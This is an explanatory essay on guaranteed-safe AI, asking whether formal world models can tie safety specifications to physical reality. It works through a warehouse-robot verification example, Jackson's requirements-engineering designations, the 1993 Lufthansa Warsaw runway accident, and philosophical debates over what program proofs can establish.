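# Whether formal world models can tie safety specifications to physical reality in guaranteed-safe AI

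## What guaranteed-safe AI proves, and about what

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that carry a mathematical guarantee about their effects, usually an upper limit on the probability that they cause harm. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and fourteen co-authors defined the family in a May 2024 position paper. Each proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the state of the world. The safety specification states, in the model's terms, which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or bounds the extent to which it does.

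Guaranteed-safe AI takes its inspiration from older branches of engineering. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann says that a civil engineer can put a bridge's chance of collapse over ten years below one in a million, provided nobody loads it beyond a stated weight. AI developers cannot make a comparable claim about a large neural network. They train it first, then look for failures on a finite list of test questions. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, explains that such testing can show that a problem exists, but finding none is weak evidence about prompts that nobody tried.

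The three components together act as a gate. An AI system, possibly a neural network that nobody understands, proposes an action or policy. The verifier uses the world model to work out what the proposal would lead to, and approves it only if the chance of violating the specification is below an agreed threshold. Ammann distinguishes this world model from any picture of the world the network may have formed in training. The world model is written in mathematics, ideally in a form people can read and criticise, and the verifier can use it even if nobody can decipher the network.

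According to Dalrymple, rules about an AI system's outputs alone suffice for some properties, such as the guarantee that a tiny change to an input never flips the output, but not for any physical kind of safety. Harm happens in the system's surroundings, so a formula about harm needs a mathematical object that represents those surroundings.

ARIA's programme has since changed course, though the form of the guarantee has stayed the same. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so fast that many of the necessary skills would probably arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, written in May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and verification and makes cybersecurity the initial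 focus.

### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the position paper defines the framework formally. S is the set of possible world states, A the set of actions the AI system can take, and O the set of observations it can receive. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions, each over the next state and observation. The specification ψ takes a policy and a model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing forbidden happens.

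m : S × A → sets of probability distributions over S × O

ψ(π, m) ∈ [0, 1]

The verifier computes ψ(π, m) or, where that is too hard, proves a bound on it.

The raw material of a specification is the predicate, a term that is true or false of each state. "The aisle is occupied" is a predicate. A person may write out its definition, perhaps in the vocabulary of physics, or a trained neural network may decide case by case when it applies. Temporal logic then combines predicates with operators about time. The operator G, for "globally", requires whatever follows it to hold at every step. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the rule that a robot must never enter an occupied aisle becomes:

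G ¬(in_aisle ∧ occupied)

A run of the model is a complete sequence of states, and each run either satisfies or violates this formula. A probabilistic specification concerns how likely a run is to satisfy it.

Researchers have checked formulas of this kind against probabilistic models since the 1980s. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) draws on about 400 publications that apply the method to airbags, pacemakers, railways and other systems. One project put mobile robots in offices and care homes, and their control software reran the checks as the map of the building changed. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI use the same methods but want to do much more with them. Dalrymple hopes AI systems will help write models of power grids and epidemics that fit together across fields and can have infinite state spaces.

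Modellers are unsure in two different ways, so m returns a set of distributions rather than just one. Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed as a probability, and a single distribution is enough to represent it. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, can't be given a single probability, so the modeller should write down a range of candidate distributions without saying which is right. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) assumes that the true model lies somewhere in such a set, and describes the set as a layer of ignorance that further information can reduce. At the extreme, the set lists possible outcomes with no probabilities attached, which computer scientists call nondeterminism.

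A proof about a set of probability distributions has to hold for the worst one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) presents the calculation as a game. The agent picks an action, then an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent. A bound that holds against this opponent holds for every distribution in the set. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) applies the same rule to controllers that must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps without leaving a safe region. The best policy is the one most likely to succeed under the least favourable probabilities.

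### A robot and an occupied aisle

One example is a robot that fetches goods from warehouse aisles where people also work. The setting is realistic, and *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) tests its method in a similar one, where a vehicle patrols a warehouse of separate rooms with automatic doors, among other vehicles and the occasional human worker. A much smaller case is enough to illustrate every part of the definition.

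The robot stops at the entrance to an aisle, where a sensor reads "clear" or "busy". It can *look*, which means waiting a minute and taking a fresh reading, or *enter*. Its policy π is to keep looking until a look returns "clear", and then enter.

A state of the model is a pair (r, w), where r is the robot's position, either at the mouth or in the aisle, and w is 1 if a worker is in the aisle and 0 if not. The predicates are in_aisle, which is true when r = "in", and occupied, which is true when w = 1.

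Let q be the probability that somebody is in the aisle during a look, and e the probability that the sensor misses a person who is there. Suppose the warehouse's records show only that q is between 0.05 and 0.20 and e is between 0.0001 and 0.0004. Each look has three possible results.

| Worker in the aisle (w) | Reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | q·e |
| 1 | busy | q·(1 − e) |
| 0 | clear | 1 − q |

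For the action *look*, m returns every distribution that a pair of q and e in those ranges can produce, and the pair may change from one look to the next. For the action *enter*, m puts the robot in the aisle, leaves w unchanged, and ends the trip.

The specification ψ(π, m) is the lowest probability, over all of nature's possible choices, that a trip satisfies G ¬(in_aisle ∧ occupied). The warehouse's owners will accept the robot if ψ(π, m) is at least 0.9999, which allows one violation in 10,000 trips.

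Let x be the highest probability of a violation that nature can bring about. A look leads straight to an unsafe entry with probability q·e. With probability q·(1 − e) it leads to another look, and the robot is back where it started. So x satisfies

x = max over q and e of [ q·e + q·(1 − e)·x ]

Nature does best with both numbers at the top of their ranges. A higher q means more looks with somebody in the aisle, and a higher e turns some of the harmless repeats into violations. With q = 0.20 and e = 0.0004 the equation reads x = 0.00008 + 0.19992·x, which gives x = 1/10,001. The proved statement, in full, is this:

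*For every choice of distributions that m allows, the probability that a trip under π violates G ¬(in_aisle ∧ occupied) is at most 1/10,001. Therefore ψ(π, m) = 10,000/10,001, which is more than 0.9999.*

The answer would be the same if the pair of numbers had to stay fixed for the whole trip. This fits a general result that Suilen and colleagues report for models where the range at one state and action does not depend on the numbers chosen at another.

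For models with millions of states, where solving such equations by hand is impractical, Suilen and colleagues describe robust value iteration, which starts from zero and recalculates each state's value against nature's worst choice until the values settle. For the robot, the first three rounds give 0.00008, 0.000096 and 0.0000992. These figures approach the true value from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. A certificate avoids this problem. Substituting the proposed limit, 0.0001, for x on the right-hand side of the equation, with nature's worst q and e, gives 0.000099992. Because this is no more than 0.0001, a standard theorem guarantees that the true x is no more than 0.0001 either. Dalrymple relies on certificates being easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI system can do the hard search, and a checker simple enough to be verified by hand can confirm the certificate.

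How useful the bound is depends heavily on the ranges. If the modeller had used the midpoint of each one, q = 0.125 and e = 0.00025, the same calculation would have given one violation in 28,001 trips, a much lower rate but one based on a guess. If the modeller had instead claimed to know nothing about q and let it run from 0 to 1, the bound on x would have risen to 1, which guarantees nothing. The model would then allow a worker to stay in the aisle forever, and the robot would keep looking until the sensor eventually missed.

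### No symbol for the warehouse

The proved statement is only about the model. The function ψ takes a policy and a model as arguments and has no argument for the warehouse itself. In the proof, w is only a quantity that equals 0 or 1, so every line of the calculation would still hold if w = 1 meant "the aisle light is on".

A more ambitious specification has the same structure. Dalrymple gives as an example a limit on the harm that an AI controller adds, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

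P( for some person v: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing) ) < 10⁻⁴

The formula requires that the chance of anyone being harmed under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had it done nothing stay below one in ten thousand. The predicate Harmed applies to the world model's outputs. The formula is therefore a strong guarantee if the model's "persons" and "harm" match the real ones, but otherwise a system can satisfy it and still injure people.

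The proposal's supporters acknowledge this. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that the guarantees hold relative to the world model, which makes assumptions, and considered it progress that these are now explicit and open to challenge. Dalrymple wants the models to serve as "ground truth" about what might happen after deployment, and therefore wants teams of humans to audit them. The point has become more important as AI systems have become better at finding proofs. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, because people will still have to check these once machines produce and verify the rest.

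The position paper states its requirements for the world model in ordinary prose. The model must be trustworthy and cover all the relevant future effects of the AI system. Where feasible, it should overapproximate those effects, meaning it should allow everything that could really happen and may allow more.

The robot's model meets some of these demands better than others. It fails on coverage because the trip ends at the moment of entry, so the model leaves out a worker who walks in behind the robot. It does better on overapproximation. If the sensor's true miss rate is 0.0002, the range for e includes that figure and the bound allows for it. But a model that allows everything supports no useful guarantee, as the case where q runs from 0 to 1 shows, and this is presumably why the requirement says "where feasible". Trustworthiness has no formula. All these demands compare m with a real building,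 but the verifier has only π, m and ψ.

Suppose the sensor is a light beam at knee height, and a worker is standing on a ladder in the aisle with both feet above the beam. The certificate still passes verification. Whether the robot is safe in the warehouse, and not just in m, depends on two things outside the definition. One is the binding of the predicate, which is whether w = 1 picks out the real situations that ought to count as occupied. The other is the fidelity of the model, which is whether q and e match what people and sensors in that building really do.

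## What it means for a formal term to be tied to the world

Software engineers were working on the gap between w = 1 and a worker on a ladder long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. They did so in requirements engineering, the part of software development that settles what a system has to achieve. Michael Jackson, a software consultant in London, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. In *The World and the Machine* (1995), he argued that developers must balance their interest in the machine they build against their interest in the world where it will work, and he partly blamed a lack of balance for the gulf between researchers and practitioners. He and Pamela Zave then gave priority to the world in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave summarizes the paper as saying that the environment is "the only thing" that matters when it comes to requirements.

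### Designations and definitions

A formal term can get its meaning in two ways. A definition explains it by means of other formal terms. A designation, in the wording that University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page takes from Zave and Jackson, is an informal description of what the term means in the environment. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives this example:

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y

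The left side is a predicate that a proof can use, and the right side is an English rule that tells people how to recognise the cases. The rule uses "genetic mother" because readers would have to guess whether plain "mother" included stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and whether "natural mother" included surrogates.

Jackson uses the stock of a warehouse to show why designations and definitions should be kept separate. Suppose an engineer designates a stock movement as an event in which some number of widgets enters or leaves the building. The engineer can then define the expected stock as the sum of all movements so far. This definition is convenient shorthand for the sum, but it doesn't connect the model to anything more in the warehouse. The actual stock, meaning the number of widgets physically there, needs its own designation. The engineer can then assert that actual and expected stock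 are always equal, and a theft can make that assertion false. If the engineer had instead defined "stock" as the sum of the movements, the model would have had no way to express theft.

The robot's owners could make the same mistake. If they define "occupied" as "something is blocking the beam", then "the beam missed somebody in an occupied aisle" becomes a contradiction, and no analysis of the model will find that case.

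Some everyday words make poor starting points for a formal description. Jackson's example is "flight" in a system for an airline. It is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, or whether two aircraft can share one flight. He therefore designates take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably, and defines a "trip" as a take-off together with the same aircraft's next landing. He concedes that even a good recognition rule is imperfect, and says it only has to be good enough for the place and period in which the system will run. "b is a bird" is precise enough for a children's zoo but not for the study of evolution. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, still cites Zave and Jackson's advice against vague and abstract terms.

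### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

Designations fix what the words mean. Engineers also have to show that the machine will bring about what the customer wants, and Jackson sets out that argument in one line:

domain knowledge, specification ⊢ requirement

The requirement is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. The specification describes how the machine behaves at its interface with the world. Domain knowledge is whatever is true of the world regardless of what the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that the requirement follows logically from the specification and domain knowledge alone.

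Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, apply the scheme to a turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer can't detect an entry, however. It can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock. A specification for the computer therefore can't mention entries, and domain knowledge has to fill the gap. Each entry needs a push of its own beforehand, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If the computer keeps the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins, and the lock engages quickly enough, then

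entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The deduction would remain sound if children learned to crawl under the barrier, but the zoo would lose money because a piece of domain knowledge had become false. Jackson and Zave word such statements so that someone watching the turnstile could refute them.

Guaranteed-safe AI has the same three parts, but it uses the word "specification" for a different one. A *safety* specification describes acceptable outcomes, so it corresponds to Jackson's requirement. His specification corresponds to the policy π, and his domain knowledge to the world model. The verifier checks the step written as ⊢. People have to check the domain knowledge and the designations by looking at the world.

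Jackson insists that engineers write designations down because a reader without them guesses what each term means from the statements that use it. When a statement looks false, the reader revises the guess instead of challenging the statement. An auditor can end up accepting a world model without designations for the same reason.

### Safe binding in symbols

Jackson's designations are informal, but the condition they need to meet for a safety proof can be written exactly. Let Ω be the set of real states of the warehouse, in all their detail, and let S be the set of model states, as before. A relation ρ assigns to each real state ω the set ρ(ω) of model states that represent it. ρ(ω) is a set because some cases are borderline. For example, a robot with its front wheels over the line might count both as at the mouth and as in the aisle. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al.,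 2024), the position paper that defined the guaranteed-safe AI family, uses a relation of the same form to define a sound abstraction.

Two predicates now need comparing. Safe_model(s) is the formal predicate that the proof uses. Safe_real(ω) is the judgement that the people who commissioned the system would make about the real state if they knew all the facts. The model's predicate is safely bound if

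for every ω in Ω and every s in ρ(ω): Safe_model(s) ⇒ Safe_real(ω)

A false-safe error is a pair that breaks this rule, in which s represents ω and Safe_model(s) is true, but ω is not safe. A false alarm is the opposite mismatch, in which s represents ω and Safe_model(s) is false, but ω is safe.

Jackson describes a false-safe error that contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written a clear designation for "valve shut".

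The rule allows any number of false alarms. Even a "safe" predicate that is true of nothing is safely bound, and a robot that obeys it never enters an aisle. A term that describes danger may err only by being true of too many situations. "Occupied" may be true of an aisle with only a coat in it, but it must be true of every aisle that is actually occupied.

If no model state represents ω, then ρ(ω) is empty and the rule holds trivially. This may happen when a collapsed rack has pinned the robot halfway into the aisle. A second condition is therefore needed. Every real state that can occur must have at least one model state that represents it.

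These definitions make it possible to work out what a bad binding costs. Let δ be the probability that a trip includes a false-safe error. A real violation can happen only if the model's own rule is violated or a false-safe error hides the danger. If the model's probabilities are right, then

P(real violation) ≤ 1/10,001 + δ

Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 the robot enters an aisle where someone is on a ladder but the model represents the aisle as empty. The bound rises to about 0.0011, eleven times the owners' limit. A better proof could shrink only the first term. Jackson writes more generally that a claim about a system can be no more accurate than the mapping between the formal terms and the informal world.

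### Binding, fidelity and observability

Binding is easily confused with fidelity and observability. Fidelity is how closely predicted changes of state match real ones, and observability is whether anyone can tell at the time that the term applies.

The same relation can define fidelity. Suppose the robot acts in a real state that a model state represents. The model is faithful if the real outcomes, translated through ρ, occur with probabilities that m allows. Defining observability requires comparing only real situations. A predicate is observable if it has the same truth value in any two situations that produce the same observations.

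The warehouse robot can fail on each count while the other two are in order.

**Binding.** The owners designate w = 1 as "a person is standing on the floor of the aisle". The ranges for q and e are accurate for people on the floor, and the sensor detects them as well as it should. When a worker climbs a ladder, w is 0, so the robot enters and hits the ladder. Every prediction was correct, and the sensor reported w correctly under the owners' designation.

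**Fidelity.** The owners now designate w = 1 as "any part of a person is between the racks, at any height", and fit a sensor that covers the whole space. Then they move the packing benches into the aisle, and somebody is now there half the time, although the model limits q to 0.20. The word "occupied" still means the right thing and the sensor still works, but with q = 0.5 and e = 0.0004, the equation for the robot's risk gives one violation in 2,501 trips, about four times the limit.

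**Observability.** Dust on the sensor makes it miss half the people in the aisle. The owners measure this and set e = 0.5 in the model, so both the term and the predictions are right. The calculation now gives one violation in nine trips, and the verifier rejects the policy. The owners avoid a false assurance but don't get a working robot. If they had left e at its old value, the model would have mispredicted the readings, and the dust would have caused a failure of fidelity instead.

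A modeller who knows that a sensor gives poor observability can include that fact in the model and obtain a correspondingly weaker guarantee, whereas errors of binding and fidelity leave the certificate looking as strong as before.

Some predicates have a clear meaning, but a system has no way to detect when they are true. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The rule is easy to write formally, but an ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button. The predicates in guaranteed-safe AI may be much harder to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification might define harm through unobserved or counterfactual variables, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome.

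They also propose a simple discount for imperfect fidelity. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy that satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 100,000, that bound is about 99% after 1,000 steps. The discount works if "wrong" includes every kind of mismatch. If the modeller estimates ε by comparing predicted and actual readings, the estimate misses the ladder, because the readings matched the predictions.

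The ladder example also shows that the wording of a designation determines which kind of mistake caused the accident. If the designation is "standing on the floor", the accident is a failure of binding and the owners have to change the term. If it is "any part of a person between the racks", the same worker makes w equal to 1, the knee-high beam misses them, and the fault is that e is much too low, so the owners have to change a number or buy a better sensor. If nobody wrote a designation, there is no fact about which repair is right. Jackson's scheme doesn't make this distinction, since it counts both mistakes as false domain knowledge. The distinction is useful in guaranteed-safe AI because the two mistakes call for different evidence. Data on how often people enter aisles can correct q, but somebody has to decide whether a person on a ladder should count.

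### Lufthansa Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched down, the aircraft's automatic logic blocked the main braking devices because its conditions for being on the ground had not yet been met. These details come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

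An A320 slows down with three devices. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The wheels also have brakes. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous in flight, so the logic locked them until the aircraft was "on ground". It had no sensor for contact with a runway, and relied on the load on the two main landing-gear legs and the speed of their wheels. In symbols, with L and R for the left and right legs:

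spoilers: (load_L ≥ 6,300 kg ∧ load_R ≥ 6,300 kg) ∨ (wheel_L > 72 kt ∧ wheel_R > 72 kt)

reversers: load_L ≥ 6,300 kg ∧ load_R ≥ 6,300 kg

The 6,300 kg is the smallest load that compresses one leg's shock absorber. The ∨ means "or", so fast-spinning wheels on both sides could release the spoilers but not the reversers.

The accident report gives two accounts of the separate rule for the wheel brakes. In the technical description, the brakes need a wheel speed above 0.8 of a computed reference speed and the 72-knot condition does not apply, but in the narrative they waited for the wheels to reach 72 knots. Such inconsistencies are easy to miss in prose. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the braking systems into a formal notation, which helped to expose ambiguities and omissions.

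The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and had added about 20 knots to the approach speed, as their manual advised. By the time they reached the runway, the wind had shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the operational limit of 10. The pilot was also banking slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed |
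|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear on ground | 770 m | 170 kt |
| 15:33:51 | Nose gear on ground | 1,028 m | 164 kt |
| 15:33:52 | Pilot selects full reverse thrust | 1,113 m | 164 kt |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear on ground | 1,525 m | 154 kt |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully out | 1,680 m | 148 kt |
| 15:34:02 | Full reverse thrust | 1,900 m | 132 kt |
| 15:34:19 | End of runway | 2,800 m | 72 kt |
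| 15:34:22 | Impact with embankment | 2,890 m | |

The aircraft weighed almost 59 tonnes, but at that speed the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left leg bore too little to compress its shock absorber. The pilot tried the wheel brakes right after first contact, found they didn't work and asked the other pilot for help. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. By the time the left leg compressed, the aircraft had used another 755 metres of a 2,800-metre runway.

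Even in the accident report, the "touchdown" times for the two main legs appear to be the moments when each leg's shock absorber had compressed enough to close a switch. The recorder data therefore can't show whether the left wheels were already brushing the wet surface during those nine seconds. The commission's synopsis describes a very light touch, with too little compression for the computer to treat it as a landing.

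The failure was in the binding, since the formal term "on ground" was false even though the aircraft had come down on the runway and needed to stop. The logic worked as designed. Once the left leg was compressed, the spoilers were fully out within two seconds, and the commission found that the aircraft was serviceable. A rule such as "the spoilers never deploy unless on_ground is true" would have held throughout the landing, and a proof of it would have been correct.

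The case against fidelity is weaker, at least for the braking logic. A different model, the airline's landing-distance tables, had a gap. The airline's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots for windshear, but the tables gave no way to calculate how much more runway the extra speed would use.

Observability is harder to judge. The computer could determine whether its own term applied, because that took only measurements of load and wheel speed, and the commission reports no fault in them. The pilots were worse informed about the landing gear, because the bounce of the right leg gave them the false impression that both legs were down. But they did know that they were on the runway and needed to brake, which is the fact the logic should have captured.

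The definition explains only part of the accident. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the aircraft's design also affected their actions. The crew could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds fits that verdict. Between the compression of the left leg and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed at about 1.9 metres per second squared. Had it slowed at that rate from the first contact, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop, with 2,030 available. Without the delay, the aircraft would probably have stopped on the runway, but its speed and late touchdown had already used up nearly all the margin.

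The direction of an error matters in a safety specification. The term "on ground" was a cautious test for letting the spoilers out, and its mistake at Warsaw was a false alarm that withheld permission when deploying them would have been safe. But the same term also determined whether the spoilers could safely stay shut, and for that decision the mistake was a false-safe error, because it treated keeping them shut as safe when it wasn't. A single true-or-false term can't be cautious about both decisions when its evidence is uncertain. The warehouse robot avoids this problem because it can wait at the mouth of the aisle without harming anyone, but an aircraft moving at 170 knots on a wet runway has no harmless default. The commission recommended that Airbus look into letting crews use spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the logic's criteria were not met.

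## The argument that a proof cannot reach beyond its model

A proof about the A320's spoiler logic would have been correct on the day the aircraft ran off the runway at Warsaw. Some philosophers and computer scientists draw a general conclusion from cases like this one, namely that no proof can guarantee anything about the physical world. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A proof relates symbols to other symbols.
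2. Nothing inside a formal system determines what its symbols refer to.
3. So no proof establishes a fact about the world.
4. So a safety guarantee about the world cannot be a proof.

If the argument is sound, it applies to every version of guaranteed-safe AI, however good the world model is. But its steps vary in strength, and even the writers who supplied them did not think proofs were useless.

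### Two descriptions that agree

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon. The people who assessed the threat dismissed it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Brian Cantwell Smith told this story in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) and asked whether a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. He thought it would not, because the programmers would have based both the program and its specification on a model that left out the moon, so the program could have met its specification and still raised the alarm.

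Smith also gives a simpler example, in which a specification requires a program to take a number C and return two numbers, A and B, such that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably satisfies it, although anyone who enters 14 presumably wants 2 and 7. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Smith concludes that what people call a proof of correctness is a proof that two formal descriptions are compatible. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead.

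Avra Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* reaches the same view from practical work. Cohn carried out formal proofs at Cambridge for Viper, a microprocessor that a British defence laboratory had designed for uses such as nuclear power plant control. She points out that logic can operate only on descriptions of a chip and of its designer's intention, and that nobody can prove these descriptions accurate. The project found errors in two of Viper's formal descriptions, but the manufactured chips did not seem to share them. This mismatch was harmless, but the proofs would have looked just as good if the errors had been in the chips instead.

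The argument so far supports the claim that proofs relate symbols to symbols, but when those symbols are about something, a proof may also tell people about that thing. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, John McCarthy (1989) uses a program that directs landing aircraft to distinguish two kinds of specification. One kind concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and stored data, for instance that it clears an aircraft to land only after receiving a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program obeys that rule is a purely mathematical question about its text. An example of the other kind is that the aircraft land safely, which depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft that ignore the system.

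McCarthy called the first kind "illocutionary" and the second "perlocutionary", after the difference between ordering someone to do something and getting them to do it. He thought that whether planes land safely could also be a mathematical question, but only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft. Guaranteed-safe AI is a plan to prove perlocutionary specifications on a large scale, using the world model as the theory. McCarthy regarded such proofs as ordinary applied mathematics, with whatever philosophical problems applied mathematics has.

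### What fixes the meaning of "occupied"

One of those problems is how the terms of the theory come to stand for pilots and aircraft. According to Smith, model theory, a branch of logic, explains how a description or program corresponds to a model, but not how the model corresponds to the world. He said in 1985 that nobody had a theory of that second relation. Many failures occur because a model doesn't match the world. The traffic lights he describes have the same fault as the robot's knee-high beam. They detect cars by the metal in them, and cyclists often wait in vain because a bicycle contains too little.

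The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further in *Models and Reality* (1980), arguing that adding more sentences to a theory could never settle what its terms refer to, even if the theory passed every possible observational test. His main tool was the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem of logic, by which any first-order theory that is true of some infinite collection is also true of collections of other infinite sizes. A simpler version of the argument, which Putnam published a year later, shuffles the things that the terms apply to, and it also works on the robot's model.

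Consider four real situations, and let the term "occupied" exchange its truth values in the last two.

| Real situation | "Occupied", usual meaning | "Occupied", swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at the mouth, nobody in the aisle | false | false |
| Robot at the mouth, worker in the aisle | true | true |
| Robot in the aisle, nobody else there | false | true |
| Robot in the aisle with a worker | true | false |

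The term "in_aisle" doesn't change, because it was already true of both swapped situations. The rest of the vocabulary has to be reinterpreted along with "occupied". The action *enter* now stands for a strange relation that leads from an empty aisle to a robot beside a worker. The "probability" of each swapped situation now stands for the other's original probability.

Once every term has a new referent, each sentence of the theory has the same truth value as before. The certificate still passes and the bound is still 1/10,001. But the rule G ¬(in_aisle ∧ occupied) now forbids the robot from being alone in the aisle and allows it to be there with a worker.

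The robot is alone in the aisle on almost every trip, so the swapped reading makes the bound false as long as "probability" still means how often something happens. Putnam replies to this objection that a sentence such as "probability means how often something happens" is just more theory, and a new interpretation can also change what its words refer to.

Philosophers who favour a causal account of reference reject this answer. They hold that "occupied" refers to occupied aisles because people in aisles caused the engineers to introduce the word and cause everyone to go on using it. This causal link exists whether or not anyone writes a sentence about it, so reinterpreting the sentence doesn't change what "occupied" refers to. The reply seems right but incomplete. When a worker triggers the sensor, the chain of causes includes a person, a pair of legs and an obstacle at knee height. Causation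 alone doesn't determine which of these "occupied" refers to, and in the ladder example they don't all occur together.

David Lewis gave a different reply in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He held that some properties mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. He called the first sort natural, and thought that a term refers to the most natural property that fits the way people use it. The swapped "occupied" groups aisles arbitrarily, since whether it applies to an aisle with a worker in it depends on where the robot is. How natural a property is depends on the world and not on anyone's theory, so reinterpreting the theory can't change it. Some philosophers don't accept that the world ranks properties in this way.

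Even if Lewis is right, his ranking does little to help the robot's owners. Engineers worry about whether "occupied" covers a worker on a ladder, not whether it secretly has the swapped meaning. It picks out an ordinary property whether or not it covers the worker, and Lewis's ranking is unlikely to favour the safer reading. Both replies also rely on something outside the formal system to fix reference, causes in one case and natural properties in the other. They are good answers to someone who thinks that nothing fixes reference, but they don't refute the second step of the argument.

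### Fetzer and the running program

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can settle how an algorithm behaves because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is a physical cause, he argued, and people can learn its effects only from experience. He concluded that a verification method that guarantees a program's performance with complete reliability "is not even a theoretical possibility".

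*Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, published Fetzer's article, and many readers were furious. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other researchers (1989) called his target a "straw man" in a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware.

Fetzer answered by pointing to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program, in any given environment, from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* without the words about the environment, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that restoring the words didn't settle the matter, since "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings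 or a mathematical description of them. The dispute over what proofs can do depends on the same ambiguity.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and one of the ten signatories, later made a point close to Fetzer's. In a column in the same magazine, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Smith had made the first point in 1985.

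The claim that no proof establishes a fact about the world is false if taken literally. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) gives a short counterexample. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and some specifications are logically true. The robot is certain to satisfy "the robot enters the aisle or it doesn't", and the proof covers the real robot as well as the model. This guarantee has no practical value because it doesn't rule out any behavior. Proving that the robot meets a specification that does rule something out requires at least one premise about the physical world, which logic alone can't supply.

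Other replies defended the ordinary practice of applying mathematics. Barwise reports that three verification researchers, Bevier, Young and a different Smith, traced software down to logic gates. They argued that the gap between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter at that level, and that anyone who denies any relation between the two must also reject physics.

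Barwise largely agreed with them about computers, which people build and understand well. He accused both sides of sometimes confusing a model with the thing it represents, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. In his account, a theorem of applied mathematics corresponds to a fact if the model fits. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but people can have excellent evidence that it does, which justifies them in believing the conclusion.

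Barwise was much less confident about whole computer systems, which have to do a job in the world. A model of such a system's surroundings may have to cover what its users believe, what they want and how well they can use a mouse. He wrote that modelling the solar system would be easy by comparison. Guaranteed-safe AI depends on models of this harder kind.

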